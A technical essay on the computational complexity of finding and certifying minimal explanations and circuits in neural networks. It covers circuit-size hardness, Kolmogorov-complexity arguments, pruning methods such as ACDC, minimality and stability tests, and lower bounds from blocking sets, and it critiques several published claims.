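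Jaakkola and colleagues proved that a smallest explanation can always be built from a selection of the input's own values, so allowing arbitrary formulas never produces anything shorter than the best list of input features. Deciding whether an explanation of a given size exists is still Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The complexity drops to NP-complete when the original formula is an AND of ORs and the output to be explained is "true". The researchers also ran a solver on puzzles about placing queens on a chessboard and on a graph problem, and the running time grew exponentially with problem size. Explaining why an arrangement was unacceptable tended to take longer than explaining why one was acceptable.

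### Smallest Boolean circuits

A Boolean circuit is a free-standing arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates, not a circuit inside a trained network. Unlike a formula, it can compute an intermediate result once and use it several times. The minimum circuit size problem (MCSP) is to decide, given a function's complete table of outputs, whether a Boolean circuit of at most s gates computes the function.

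The minimum circuit size problem (MCSP) is in NP because a checker can run a proposed Boolean circuit on every row of the function's truth table. But the table doubles in length with every input bit. A function of 20 bits has a table of 1,048,576 entries, and the table for a function of a 784-pixel black-and-white image is far too long to write down. For a realistic model, the checker is given the network instead of the table. The problem then has the same form as the one for formulas and is also in Σ₂ᵖ.

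Whether MCSP is NP-complete has been an open question since Leonid Levin's early work on NP-completeness. *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle* (Ilango, 2023) shows that SAT reduces to a version of MCSP in which the Boolean circuits may also contain gates that look up values of a random function. Ilango considers this the strongest evidence yet that MCSP is NP-complete.

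Whether MCSP is NP-hard appears to have remained an open question through 2026. In June, *The Switching Lemma shows what the Switching Lemma cannot prove* (Loff, Sherif and colleagues, 2026) still described the NP-hardness of MCSP as a conjecture. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 open problems, as Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). Fortnow had an AI model compile the results in theoretical computer science on a web page, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), and none of the titles there concerns MCSP or minimising Boolean circuits.

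The lack of a proof that MCSP is NP-hard is weak evidence that it is easy. In *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size*, Cavalar, de Rezende and colleagues (2026) recall a result of Kabanets and Cai that helps explain why such a proof is hard to find. Proving NP-hardness by the usual kind of reduction would also prove that certain problems need very large Boolean circuits, which nobody knows how to do. They also note that the hardness of problems like MCSP follows from standard cryptographic assumptions.

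More is known about a variant that suits local claims, in which the checker has only a list of inputs with their outputs. Cavalar and colleagues report that deciding whether a small Boolean circuit fits such a list is NP-hard. Some related results assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted this October. They include the proof that minimising a formula is hard when the checker has its complete truth table, and Cavalar and colleagues' results about approximating the size of Boolean circuits without NOT gates. These results are no longer proven, but Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the hypothesis's consequences may still be true.

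| Candidates | What the checker has | Is there a candidate of at most a given size? |
|---|---|---|
| Any program | A finite table | Undecidable |
| Any program, with a time limit | A finite table | In NP; not known to be NP-complete |
| Boolean circuits | The complete table | In NP; conjectured to be NP-complete |
| Boolean circuits | A list of examples | NP-complete |
| Formulas | A formula | In Σ₂ᵖ and coNP-hard |
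| Boolean circuits | A network or Boolean circuit | In Σ₂ᵖ and coNP-hard |

### The natural-proofs barrier

Certifying that no smaller Boolean circuit exists means proving a lower bound on circuit size for one particular function. Almost every function needs an enormous Boolean circuit, because there are far more functions than small circuits, but proving that a specified function needs one is much harder. According to Loff and colleagues, the best lower bounds for general Boolean circuits are still only about 5n gates for a function of n input bits. For a 784-pixel image, that is about 3,900 gates. Short of an exhaustive search, known methods could not show that a million-gate circuit is the smallest for its function.

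In the 1990s, Razborov and Rudich found an explanation for this lack of progress. They noticed that the lower-bound proofs known at the time all contained a test for hard functions with three properties:

- **Useful:** the function in question passes, and every function with a small Boolean circuit fails.
- **Large:** a noticeable fraction of all functions pass.
- **Constructive:** a computer can run the test quickly, given the function's complete table.

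A proof of this kind is called natural. Razborov and Rudich showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no natural proof can establish that a function needs more than a polynomial number of gates. As with MINKT, the test would break a good encryption method, because a table filled in by that method has a small Boolean circuit and fails the test, while a random table often passes.

The barrier applies directly to programs that read a function's table and sometimes certify that no Boolean circuit with fewer than s gates computes it, where s is large enough for the encryption method to fit in fewer than s gates. If such a program is fast and its certificates are always correct, it must leave almost every function uncertified, even though almost every function needs more than s gates.

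This barrier does not rule out certificates for trained networks. The functions that networks learn are a tiny and unusual fraction of all functions, so a certifier could rely on a property that random functions lack. Someone might also supply a proof that is hard to find but easy to check, because the barrier applies to tests that start from the table alone. But nobody has identified a property of trained networks that would yield strong lower bounds for general Boolean circuits.

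Much stronger lower bounds are known when the candidate explanations are shallow circuits. To determine whether the number of ones among n bits is odd, a Boolean circuit with d layers, whose AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs, needs about 2 to the power n^(1/(d−1)) gates, up to a constant factor in the exponent. Loff and colleagues found that most lower-bound proofs for shallow circuits use a test that a shallow circuit can run. They proved, without cryptographic assumptions, that such proofs cannot establish lower bounds above 2 to the power n^(7/(d−5)), so existing methods have limited room for improvement even for shallow circuits.

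November's proof that VP ≠ VNP shows that strong lower bounds are possible in other settings. It establishes that computing a polynomial called the permanent takes more than a polynomial number of additions and multiplications, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity. This bound does not carry over to Boolean circuits, which can work on the individual bits of a number and need not construct the polynomial.

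### Two attempts to prove limits on explaining AI

Rao applies Kolmogorov complexity to explanations of AI models. The central result, the Complexity Gap Theorem, is that an explanation with substantially lower Kolmogorov complexity than the model must disagree with it on some input. This follows immediately from the definition, which assigns complexity to a function rather than to the program or network that computes it. Two systems that agree on every input therefore have the same complexity.

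The theorem therefore does not show that a large network needs a long explanation. For the six-component toy network that computes x₂, the explanation "output x₂" is exactly right and simpler than the network. This contradicts Rao's conclusion that no representation simpler than the model can explain it perfectly. A network with a billion weights could likewise have a Kolmogorov complexity of a few hundred bits.

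Another of Rao's theorems would go beyond the definitions, but it is false as stated. The theorem is that, for a random function from n bits to one bit, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table is almost certainly wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. For n = 20, the table has 1,048,576 bits. A program could store 60% of it, about 629,000 bits, and give every other input whichever output is more common among the missing entries. It would be wrong on at most half of the remaining 40%, or 20% of all inputs. Rao's counting argument works for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length. This corrected result describes random functions, but trained networks are useful because the functions they learn are not random.

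Rao also considers functions whose output changes only gradually as the input changes. Dividing the input space into small cells and storing one value per cell gives an explanation whose length grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, which sets an upper limit on the length needed. Rao's matching lower limit cannot hold for every such function, because a constant function changes gradually and has a very short explanation. The proof that explanations of a small region need far fewer bits is also incomplete, because it leaves out the bits needed to store or compute the values in the region's cells.

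Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, study models that produce outputs at random, as language models do. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the model's output probabilities to any desired precision. Up to small terms, they prove that

L + E[log₂(1/q(Y|X))] ≥ E[C(Y|X)]

where L is the length of the explanation, X is an input, Y is the correct output, and q(Y|X) is the probability that the model gives to that output. E denotes an average over the inputs and outputs that the model encounters. C(Y|X) is the length of the shortest program that produces Y when it receives X.

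The inequality holds because a good model compresses its outputs. If the explanation gives the probabilities, a standard code can specify the correct output in about log₂(1/q(Y|X)) bits. The explanation and the code together form a program that turns X into Y, so their combined length cannot be less than that of the shortest such program. Suzuki and Wang conclude that in a complex environment, a model that performs well cannot have an explanation that is both completely faithful and short enough to understand.

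This inequality has content beyond its definitions, but it is much weaker than the conclusion suggests. A program can always produce Y by containing a copy of it, so C(Y|X) is never much more than the length of Y. If a chatbot's answers average 200 words, or roughly 10,000 bits, the inequality can never require an explanation much longer than 200 words, a length people can easily read.

A single explanation has to account for every input, whereas the inequality applies to only one output at a time. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a million unrelated questions, with 20 bits per answer and no pattern among the answers. A completely faithful explanation then needs about 20 million bits, but the lower bound from the inequality is at most about 20 bits. Applying the same compression argument to all million answers at once would give the right figure. That would require a proof that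 this particular list of answers has no much shorter description, and Chaitin's theorem rules out such proofs once the list is complex enough. Suzuki and Wang may well be right that large language models have no short, completely faithful explanation, but their inequality does not prove it.

### The shortest description depends on the language

Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the choice of programming language. Suppose there are two explanations of how a network finds the median of a list. One is "sort the list and take the middle item". The other is "keep discarding the largest and smallest items until one is left". The first is probably shorter in a language with a built-in sorting command. The second may be shorter in a language that has commands for finding the largest and smallest items but not for sorting.

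The invariance theorem limits how much a function's complexity can depend on the language. For any two general-purpose languages, there is a constant c such that the complexities of every function g in the two languages differ by at most c bits. The proof uses an interpreter, written in the second language, that runs programs written in the first. Attaching it to the shortest program for g in the first language gives a program for g in the second that is longer only by the length of the interpreter. The same argument with the languages swapped completes the proof.

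Rao describes the difference as a constant factor that becomes negligible for complex functions. The constant is added, not multiplied, and it is negligible only if the programs are much longer than the interpreter. The explanations people hope to read are short. If the interpreter takes 5,000 bits and the two explanations of the median take 100 and 160 bits, either could be shorter in another language under the theorem. The theorem guarantees the ranking only if the lengths differ by more than 2c, which is 10,000 bits here.

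Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, notes that on finite data, one can choose a language to fit any measure of simplicity. At the extreme, someone could add a one-bit command that produces a favoured explanation. So a claim to have the shortest explanation means little unless its author chose the language without regard to the candidate explanations.

Musat's own theorem treats neural networks as a kind of programming language. It covers transformers that apply the same block repeatedly and store each weight with fixed precision. For these networks, the smallest total weight size needed to compute a function approaches K/log₂K, in suitable units, as the function's Kolmogorov complexity K grows. Training often penalises large weights, so the theorem may help explain why training favours simple functions. But it describes the best possible network, which training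 may not find, and it gives no guarantee for functions of low complexity. It also implies that no general method can compute the smallest weight size, since such a method would reveal enough about K to lead to the contradiction above.

Even with a fixed language, "simplest" can mean several things. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of entities in an explanation, its description length in a particular code, and its Kolmogorov complexity. These measures can rank explanations differently. Counting entities, for instance, gives an elaborate component the same weight as a trivial one.

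### What description-length scores establish

Description length is the most practical of these measures because anyone can calculate it. Researchers can use it to score sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. They can also score parameter decompositions, which split a model's weights into components so that only a few matter for any one input. In both cases, the score is the number of bits needed to state which features or components are active and how strongly. A full description must also include the dictionary or the components.

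Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 features, of which 32 are active for each word. Naming the 32 features takes about 330 bits, and giving each one's strength to 8 bits of precision takes another 256. The total of 586 bits is only an upper bound on the length of the shortest description for a reader who already has the dictionary and the decoding rules. If the active features always formed one of 1,000 fixed groups, 10 bits would be enough to name them, and the total would fall to 266 bits plus the bits needed to list the groups once. The original code would still use 586 bits, because it treats every combination of 32 features as equally likely.

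A description-length score is therefore an upper bound on the length of the shortest description. A better dictionary or code can lower the bound, but running out of improvements, even after a long series of them, doesn't establish a lower bound. Rao's formulas for the complexity of linear models, decision trees and neural networks also give only upper bounds, because they count the bits needed to write down a model's parameters. A one-line program may compute the same function as a network with a million weights.

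The upper bound also applies only at the accuracy the description achieves. Sparse autoencoders usually reconstruct activations with some error, so 586 bits may be enough for an approximate description but too few for an exact one. Two scores are comparable only if the descriptions have similar errors and both scores include the bits needed to specify the dictionaries. Otherwise, a method can appear to find a shorter explanation by leaving out more of the model's behaviour or by moving information into an uncounted dictionary.

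## What pruning algorithms and statistical tests establish

Most automated methods find circuits by pruning. They start with the whole network and remove components for as long as the rest stays faithful. Like a description-length score, the size of the resulting circuit is an upper bound. If pruning ends with a faithful circuit of 40 components, the smallest faithful circuit has at most 40. The removals that were tested determine whether pruning also gives a reason to think that no smaller circuit exists.

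### Three ways to prune

Greedy pruning goes through the components once, in a fixed order. It permanently removes a component if the remaining circuit still passes the faithfulness test Φ, and otherwise keeps it. A network with n components therefore takes n tests.

One pass of greedy pruning may leave unneeded components, because removing a later component can make an earlier one unnecessary. Suppose a network outputs 1 if a + b − c is greater than 0, and all three neurons equal 1 on the input of interest. In the order a, b, c, greedy pruning keeps a because b − c is 0, keeps b because a − c is 0, and then removes c. With c gone, either a or b is enough. The final circuit {a, b} is therefore not even quasi-minimal, since no single removal breaks it. Hadad and colleagues prove only that greedy pruning passes through a quasi-minimal circuit at some stage, which in this example is the full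 network.

Exhaustive pruning repeats the pass until a complete pass removes nothing. The result is locally minimal, because the last pass tested removing every remaining component. In the example, a second pass removes a and leaves {b}. If each pass removes only one component, the number of tests can reach n(n + 1)/2.

Adolfi and colleagues use a binary search, which needs far fewer tests. It lists the components and looks for a point at which removing one more breaks faithfulness. Such a point must exist if the whole network is faithful and the empty circuit is not. The search first removes the first half of the list. If the rest is faithful, the search continues in the second half; otherwise, it continues in the first. Each test halves the range until it contains one component. The search returns the last faithful circuit it found, which is quasi-minimal because removing that component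 breaks faithfulness.

The table gives the costs for the version of GPT-2 small with 2,041 edges.

| Method | Tests for n components | Tests for 2,041 edges | Guarantee for the final circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | About log₂ n | 11 | Quasi-minimal |
| Greedy | n | 2,041 | Faithful |
| Exhaustive | At most n(n + 1)/2 | At most 2,083,861 | Locally minimal |

Greedy pruning has a much better guarantee under a monotone test, where a single pass produces a subset-minimal circuit.

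The number of tests matters most when each test is slow. Hadad and colleagues greedily pruned a digit-reading network of 31 neurons in about 0.3 seconds when Φ checked only sampled inputs. When Φ required a proof that the circuit stays within tolerance throughout a neighbourhood of the inputs, pruning took about ten minutes, or 20 seconds per neuron. The proof requirement increased circuit size only from about 13 neurons to 16. Pruning an image classifier with 72 filters took about 50 minutes. At that speed, pruning it exhaustively could take up to 30 hours. On the digit network, binary search finished sooner than greedy pruning but found larger circuits.

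### How the order changes the answer

On the six-component XOR network, greedy pruning in any order ends at {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅}, which is five times as large as the smallest circuit, {v₁}. Going from v₁ to v₆, for example, it keeps v₁ because the other five components cancel to 0 without it. It keeps v₂, v₃, v₄ and v₅ because removing any one of them leaves its partner with nothing to cancel it, and it removes only v₆. Hadad and colleagues describe this five-component circuit only as quasi-minimal, but it is also locally minimal, so exhaustive pruning stops there too.

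For the binary search, the order does matter:

- **From v₁ to v₆:** the first test removes v₁, v₂ and v₃. The rest outputs 0, so the test fails. The second test removes only v₁ and also fails. The search returns the whole network.
- **From v₆ to v₁:** the first test removes v₆, v₅ and v₄. The rest outputs x₂, so the test passes. The second test also removes v₃ and fails. The search returns {v₁, v₂, v₃}.

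In the second order, binary search finds a smaller circuit with two tests than greedy pruning finds with six, because it happens to remove v₄ and v₅ together, and they cancel each other. In general, though, binary search gives a weaker guarantee of minimality for its final circuit than exhaustive pruning does.

Hadad and colleagues also construct ordinary neural networks in which the gap can be arbitrarily large. One hidden neuron carries the input x to the output, and the others form any number of pairs in which one neuron adds x and the other subtracts it. Removing any single neuron breaks the network, so greedy and exhaustive pruning return all of it. With 500 pairs, they keep 1,001 hidden neurons when one would be enough.

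The circuit that greedy pruning finds depends on the order in which it tests components when some can substitute for others. Suppose an attention head can produce a behaviour alone, and a chain of 40 other heads can also produce it. If greedy pruning tests the single head first, it removes that head and then has to keep all 40 in the chain. If it tests the chain first, it keeps only the single head. Both circuits are subset-minimal, so even checking every subset, as Senthil Kumar did on small circuits, would not reveal that one is 40 times as large as necessary.

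Researchers usually fix the order by convention, working back from the output towards the input. This makes a result reproducible, but it can also make different results look more alike than they are. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of a formal proof and compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights are zero. The two models' ten highest-scoring attention heads overlapped heavily when a fixed rule chose between heads with equal scores, but the overlap fell sharply when the choice was random, so much of the apparent agreement came from the fixed rule.

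### ACDC and the quasi-minimal task

The best-known pruning method for language models is Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. ACDC works backward from the output through the model's computational graph, testing one edge at a time. It replaces the edge's activation with one from a different prompt and measures how much the model's predictions change, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. If the replacement increases the divergence by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the edge.

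ACDC is greedy pruning, except that it evaluates each removal by the divergence that removal adds rather than by the total divergence from the original model, so many small changes can accumulate. With a threshold of 0.01, for example, 500 removals that each add 0.009 would produce a total divergence of 4.5. Showing that the final circuit is faithful therefore requires a separate test.

Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC recovered most of the components that earlier researchers had identified by hand, and all of the circuit in some toy models. A later overview, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), credits ACDC with rediscovering "complete circuits", including the one for choosing the right name. This overstates the result, because Conmy and colleagues say that ACDC tends to miss the heads in that circuit that push against the correct name. If the score is the gap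 between the right name and the wrong one, removing these heads widens the gap, so a test that measures only drops in performance classifies them as useless.

Adolfi and colleagues think ACDC's successes mostly consist of finding quasi-minimal circuits, because ACDC runs in polynomial time and is therefore unlikely to solve a problem as hard as finding the smallest circuit. A quasi-minimal circuit is easy to find and still useful, because researchers can disable its known breaking point to stop the behaviour. This would explain why ACDC's circuits often contain unnecessary parts and fail on inputs outside the dataset.

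The conclusion is plausible, but worst-case hardness does not show that ACDC failed on GPT-2. The toy networks give a more direct reason for doubt, because components that cancel each other out survive when they are tested for removal one at a time. The toy networks also show that a single pass can return a circuit that is not even quasi-minimal. ACDC kept each edge because cutting it did damage when it was tested, but later removals may have made that edge unnecessary. Retesting each edge of the final circuit would settle this, and would take at most 100 further tests for a circuit of 100 edges.

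### The minimality score for the name circuit

Researchers who find a circuit by hand need a separate test of whether its parts are necessary. The most influential one is the minimality criterion of Wang and colleagues, which allows for backup heads. Let F(C) be the average performance of circuit C. For every component v in C, there must be a set K of other components in C for which

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

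is large, where the backslash means "without" and K ∪ {v} is K together with v.

*An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* illustrates the role of K with a task that needs component A and either B₁ or B₂. The full circuit scores 1, and A alone scores 0.5. Removing only B₁ has no effect, because A and B₂ are sufficient. But if K = {B₂} is removed first, removing B₁ lowers the score from 1 to 0.5, so B₁ meets the criterion. Wang and colleagues used similar reasoning to choose a K for each of the 26 heads in their circuit. The circuit met this criterion but failed the most demanding of their other tests.

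A researcher can certify a claim of this kind by listing one set K for each head, and anyone can then confirm it with two measurements per head, or 52 in total. Showing that a head does not meet the criterion is much harder, because each head has 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible sets K. Unlike this kind of claim, a claim that a circuit is the smallest is easy to refute but hard to confirm.

The criterion is easy to certify because it is weak. It excludes a component that never has any effect, such as v₆ in the XOR network, but v₁ to v₅ all meet it. Niels and Iván give a similar example in which A does the whole task and two other components output −1 and +1. Removing only one of those two ruins the result, so the circuit of all three meets the criterion, although A alone performs just as well. Even the circuit {A, −1} meets it, although it fails at the task and would work perfectly without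 the −1. This happens because the formula uses the absolute difference, so a component that only does harm counts as necessary.

Whether a circuit counts as minimal also depends on how the researcher divides the network into components. If a researcher treats −1 and +1 as a single component, its output is always 0, so removing it changes nothing and the three-part circuit no longer counts as minimal, even though the network's computation hasn't changed. Local minimality also depends on this choice, so a researcher who divides a network more finely can turn a circuit that fails either test into one that passes.

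### Testing edges against chance

Deciding whether a difference is "large" requires a comparison. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran Velez and colleagues, 2024) supplied one by turning the requirements for a circuit into statistical tests of whether the circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal.

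The minimality test checks each edge of the circuit in turn. To estimate the typical effect of removing an irrelevant edge, the researchers extend the circuit with a random path from the rest of the model and measure the effect of removing one of the added edges. They repeat this to get a range of effects. An edge of the original circuit passes if removing it has a clearly larger effect than removing most of the randomly added edges.

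Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six published circuits. The two synthetic circuits, which had been written into the models' weights, had the properties that an ideal circuit should have. The four from trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees. The results for the synthetic circuits support the tests because the right answer was known in advance. They are weaker evidence about circuits in trained models, where cancelling and redundant components are more likely.

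If every edge passes, the researcher has evidence for a statistical version of local minimality, meaning that each edge matters to the current circuit on inputs like those in the sample and with this method of ablation. The test does not cover removing edges in groups or circuits built from other parts of the network.

More sampling cannot close this last gap, because a single faithful circuit of 25 heads would refute the claim that the 26-head circuit is the smallest. Random sampling works well for faithfulness. If a circuit matches the model on 300 randomly chosen inputs, one can be 95% confident that it disagrees with the model on at most about 1% of inputs from the same source. Similarly, if none of a million random 25-head circuits is faithful, one can be 95% confident that at most about three in a million are. But GPT-2 small has about 6 × 10²⁷ such circuits, so around 2 × 10²² of them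 could still be faithful.

### Certificates of stability

Pruning results also depend on which examples the researcher used. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reviews work by Méloux and colleagues reporting that even paraphrasing the prompts can change a circuit considerably. The paper also presents a method for certifying that a component's place in a circuit does not depend on a few particular examples. This method can be added to any algorithm that turns a dataset into a circuit.

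The method deletes each example from the dataset with a fixed probability p, runs the algorithm on what is left, and repeats this many times. If a component appears in more than a fraction τ of the resulting circuits, the method certifies it as part of the circuit. If it is absent from more than a fraction τ, the method certifies it as outside. Otherwise the method abstains, and the component is left out. The certificate covers up to r changes to the dataset, where each change adds, deletes or replaces one example and

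r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋,

with the brackets meaning "rounded down".

The formula holds because, if two datasets differ by r changes, the random deletions remove all of the differing examples with probability p^r, and the algorithm then runs on the same data in both cases. A component's frequency can therefore differ by at most 1 − p^r. If the frequency was above τ, it stays above one half as long as p^r is at least 1.5 − τ. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, this gives r = 5. Protecting against many changes requires deleting most of the data. Even at p = 0.9, which leaves about ten of 100 examples for each run, r cannot exceed 6 for any τ.

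Anani and colleagues write that the certified circuit "provably remains unchanged" under r changes, but the formula supports a weaker guarantee. Suppose an algorithm includes a component unless one particular example is present, and the original dataset lacks that example. The component appears in every run and is certified as inside the circuit. If someone adds the example, it survives the deletions in 10% of runs, so the component's frequency falls to 90%. That is below τ = 0.95, so the method abstains after a single change. The formula does guarantee that a component certified as inside will still appear in most runs, so it cannot become certified as outside. It guarantees nothing about components on which the method abstained, and these could enter the circuit after a small change.

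In experiments on image classifiers, the certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary circuits on unfamiliar kinds of images. On language tasks with GPT-2 small, they used up to 80% fewer edges with equal or better accuracy. In one case, the method kept neurons that respond to a crocodile's teeth and dropped one that responds to birds, which presumably appeared in some of the crocodile photographs. When a certified circuit is smaller than the ordinary one and at least as accurate, the ordinary circuit cannot be the smallest with that accuracy, but the certified circuit may not be the smallest either.

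A circuit can be stable without being minimal, and vice versa. An algorithm that always returns the whole network is perfectly stable, because every component appears in every run. Greedy pruning of the XOR network is also perfectly stable when Φ checks all four inputs, but it always returns five components where one is enough.

The opposite happens in the task that needs A and either B₁ or B₂, where {A, B₁} and {A, B₂} are both smallest circuits. If small differences in the data lead the algorithm to choose each half the time, the method certifies A and abstains on B₁ and B₂. The certified circuit, {A}, is stable and smaller than either of the others, but it scores only 0.5 and is not faithful.

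## Proving a lower bound on the size of a circuit

Pruning gives only an upper bound on the size of the smallest faithful circuit. To show that a seven-component circuit is the smallest, we also need a lower bound, which is a proof that every faithful circuit has at least seven components. A weaker lower bound is still useful. If every faithful circuit has at least five components, the seven-component circuit is at most 7/5 times the size of the smallest one. In *Towards Formal XAI*, Bassan and Katz (2022) computed such bounds for explanations made of input features, and Hadad and colleagues extended the method to circuits.

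The method uses faithfulness tests for which one failure rules out a vast number of circuits, so it does not have to test small circuits one by one.

### Monotone tests

Under a monotone test, adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, so removing components from an unfaithful circuit never makes it faithful. Suppose a researcher removes one attention head from GPT-2 small and the other 143 heads fail the test. Every circuit without that head is a subset of those 143, so it fails too, and this one test rules out half of the 2¹⁴⁴ possible circuits.

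This property is also why greedy pruning ends at a subset-minimal circuit when the test is monotone. Suppose pruning ended at a circuit C, but a smaller faithful circuit C′ lay inside it. Some component v would then belong to C but not to C′. Pruning kept v because removing it from the circuit at that stage made the test fail. But the circuit without v still contained all of C′, so it would have passed a monotone test. Therefore no such C′ can exist, and n tests are enough to establish what would otherwise require checking every subset of C.

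The test for the six-component XOR network is not monotone, since {v₁} is faithful and {v₁, v₂} is not. Tests on language models can also be non-monotone, for a similar reason. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes attention heads that act as "brakes" on a behaviour, and a circuit of 189 heads that performs better alone than the intact model. Adding such a head can lower a circuit's performance, so a circuit that barely passes a test of minimum performance may fail once the head is added.

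### When activations can recombine freely

Hadad and colleagues give a condition under which a test must be monotone. Their test uses an input domain, on which the circuit has to match the model, and a patching domain, whose inputs supply activations for the removed components. To pass, a circuit must stay within tolerance of the model for every input z in the input domain and every input z′ in the patching domain.

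This test is monotone if the patching domain contains the input domain and the activations are "closed under concatenation", meaning that any values some components can take may occur together with any values the other components can take. Suppose C passes and we add a component v. In the larger circuit, v has its value on z, while the components still missing have their values on z′. Under the closure condition, some input in the patching domain produces this combination of values. C passed when patched with that combination, and the larger circuit gives the same output, so it passes too.

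In the XOR network, v₂ and v₃ always have the same value, so the combination v₂ = 0 and v₃ = 1 never occurs and the condition fails. If all four inputs can supply patches, {v₁} passes, because v₂ and v₃ come from the same input and cancel. But {v₁, v₂} fails, because v₂ now follows the current input while v₃ may come from a different one. A test that allowed every combination of values would be monotone, but {v₁} would fail it. The smallest faithful circuit would then grow from one component to five, with the extra four needed only for combinations that the network never produces.

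Trained networks probably rarely meet the condition. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) consider two activations that range over a disc of radius r. One input may produce (r, 0) and another (0, r), but mixing them gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc. They prove that mixing coordinates eventually leaves the natural range for every shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes. They also found that activations differed from natural ones after each of three common kinds of intervention, although some such differences are harmless.

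The condition is even harder to meet in a network with several layers. In an ordinary layered network, the first layer's values determine the values of all later components. If the components include the whole first layer, the condition can therefore hold only if every later component is constant over the patching domain. The published proof also assumes that each component in the circuit has the same value as in the full model, which is not generally true when the component receives input from a patched one. The theorem is therefore mostly useful for components in a single layer.

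One repair would be to give each component an interval wide enough to contain every value it could compute when the earlier components take any values in their own intervals. A circuit would pass only if it withstood every combination of values from the intervals of the missing components. This test is monotone in networks with any number of layers, because the value of an added component always lies within its interval. But the intervals tend to widen from layer to layer, so the test becomes very strict and the circuits that pass it may be large. A lower bound under the strict test also need not hold for the original test, which smaller circuits may pass.

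### Blocking sets

A set of components is a blocking set if every faithful circuit contains at least one of them. When the faithfulness test is monotone, a researcher can confirm a blocking set with one run, by removing it from the whole network. If the remaining network fails, so does every smaller circuit within it.

Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set. Under a monotone test, every circuit that meets this condition is also faithful, because the components outside an unfaithful circuit form a blocking set. The smallest faithful circuit is therefore a minimum hitting set of the blocking sets, meaning a smallest set that contains a member of each. Hadad and colleagues prove this and the dual result, that a minimum hitting set of all the faithful circuits is a smallest blocking set.

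*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) describes the same duality for input features, where the counterpart of a blocking set is a set of features that can change the output when they vary. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) traces the idea to Raymond Reiter's work on diagnosing faulty systems. Finding a minimum hitting set is NP-hard, but *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern solvers can do it in practice, and that this is often faster than searching directly for the smallest explanation.

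Suppose a network has four components, a, b, c and d, and a circuit is faithful if it contains d and either a or both b and c. This test is monotone. If greedy pruning tries to remove a first, it succeeds, because {b, c, d} is faithful, but it then can't remove b, c or d. The resulting circuit is subset-minimal, but {a, d} is also faithful and is smaller.

The minimal blocking sets are {d}, {a, b} and {a, c}. Every faithful circuit needs d, and one without a also needs both b and c. The smallest faithful circuit is the minimum hitting set, {a, d}. The sets {d} and {a, b} are enough to prove that a faithful circuit needs at least two components, because it must contain a member of each and they have no members in common. Three tests therefore confirm that {a, d} is the smallest faithful circuit: {a, d} passes, {a, b, c} fails, and {c, d} fails.

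Disjoint blocking sets do not always give the best possible bound. If a circuit is faithful when it contains at least two of a, b and c, the minimal blocking sets are {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c}. Any two of these overlap, so disjoint sets prove only that one component is necessary. Using all three sets proves that two are necessary, because no single component hits all three. In larger collections, confirming the size of a minimum hitting set can be hard.

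### Finding the bound step by step

The algorithm of Hadad and colleagues searches for blocking sets from smallest to largest. It first removes each component separately from the full network, then each pair that does not contain a blocking set it has already found, and so on up to a chosen size. After each round, a solver finds a minimum hitting set of the blocking sets found so far. The size of this hitting set is a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit, because every faithful circuit must contain a component from each blocking set. If the hitting set is faithful, it is the smallest circuit and the search stops.

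In the four-component example, the search takes two rounds.

| Round | Removed | What is left | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b, c, d | Yes |
| 1 | b | a, c, d | Yes |
| 1 | c | a, b, d | Yes |
| 1 | d | a, b, c | No, so {d} is a blocking set |
| 2 | a, b | c, d | No, so {a, b} is a blocking set |
| 2 | a, c | b, d | No, so {a, c} is a blocking set |
| 2 | b, c | a, d | Yes |

After round 1, the minimum hitting set is {d}. This gives a lower bound of one, but {d} fails the faithfulness test. After round 2, the minimum hitting set is {a, d}, which passes. The whole search takes nine tests, including the two on the hitting sets.

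Bassan and Katz consider only single features and pairs. Their lower bound is the number of features that can change the output alone, plus the smallest number of features needed to include at least one from every remaining pair that can change it. In the example, d and a each contribute one, so the bound is again two. Meanwhile, a second process prunes features to find an upper bound. Their test is monotone without any special condition because every feature outside the explanation can take any value in its range, independently of the others.

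The lower bound for circuits fails if the test is not monotone. In the XOR network with the original test, removing any one of v₁ to v₅ breaks faithfulness, so the algorithm records five blocking sets of one component each. Their minimum hitting set is {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅}, which is faithful, so the algorithm returns it as the smallest circuit, even though the smallest is {v₁}. Greedy pruning ends at the same five components, so agreement between the two methods is no evidence that either is right.

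Checking that a circuit is the smallest is coNP-complete even when the test is monotone. The test is monotone for the friendship network used in the hardness proofs, because the network has no negative connections between neurons and adding neurons to a faithful circuit therefore never breaks it. Finding the smallest circuit can thus require an enormous search for blocking sets even with a monotone test.

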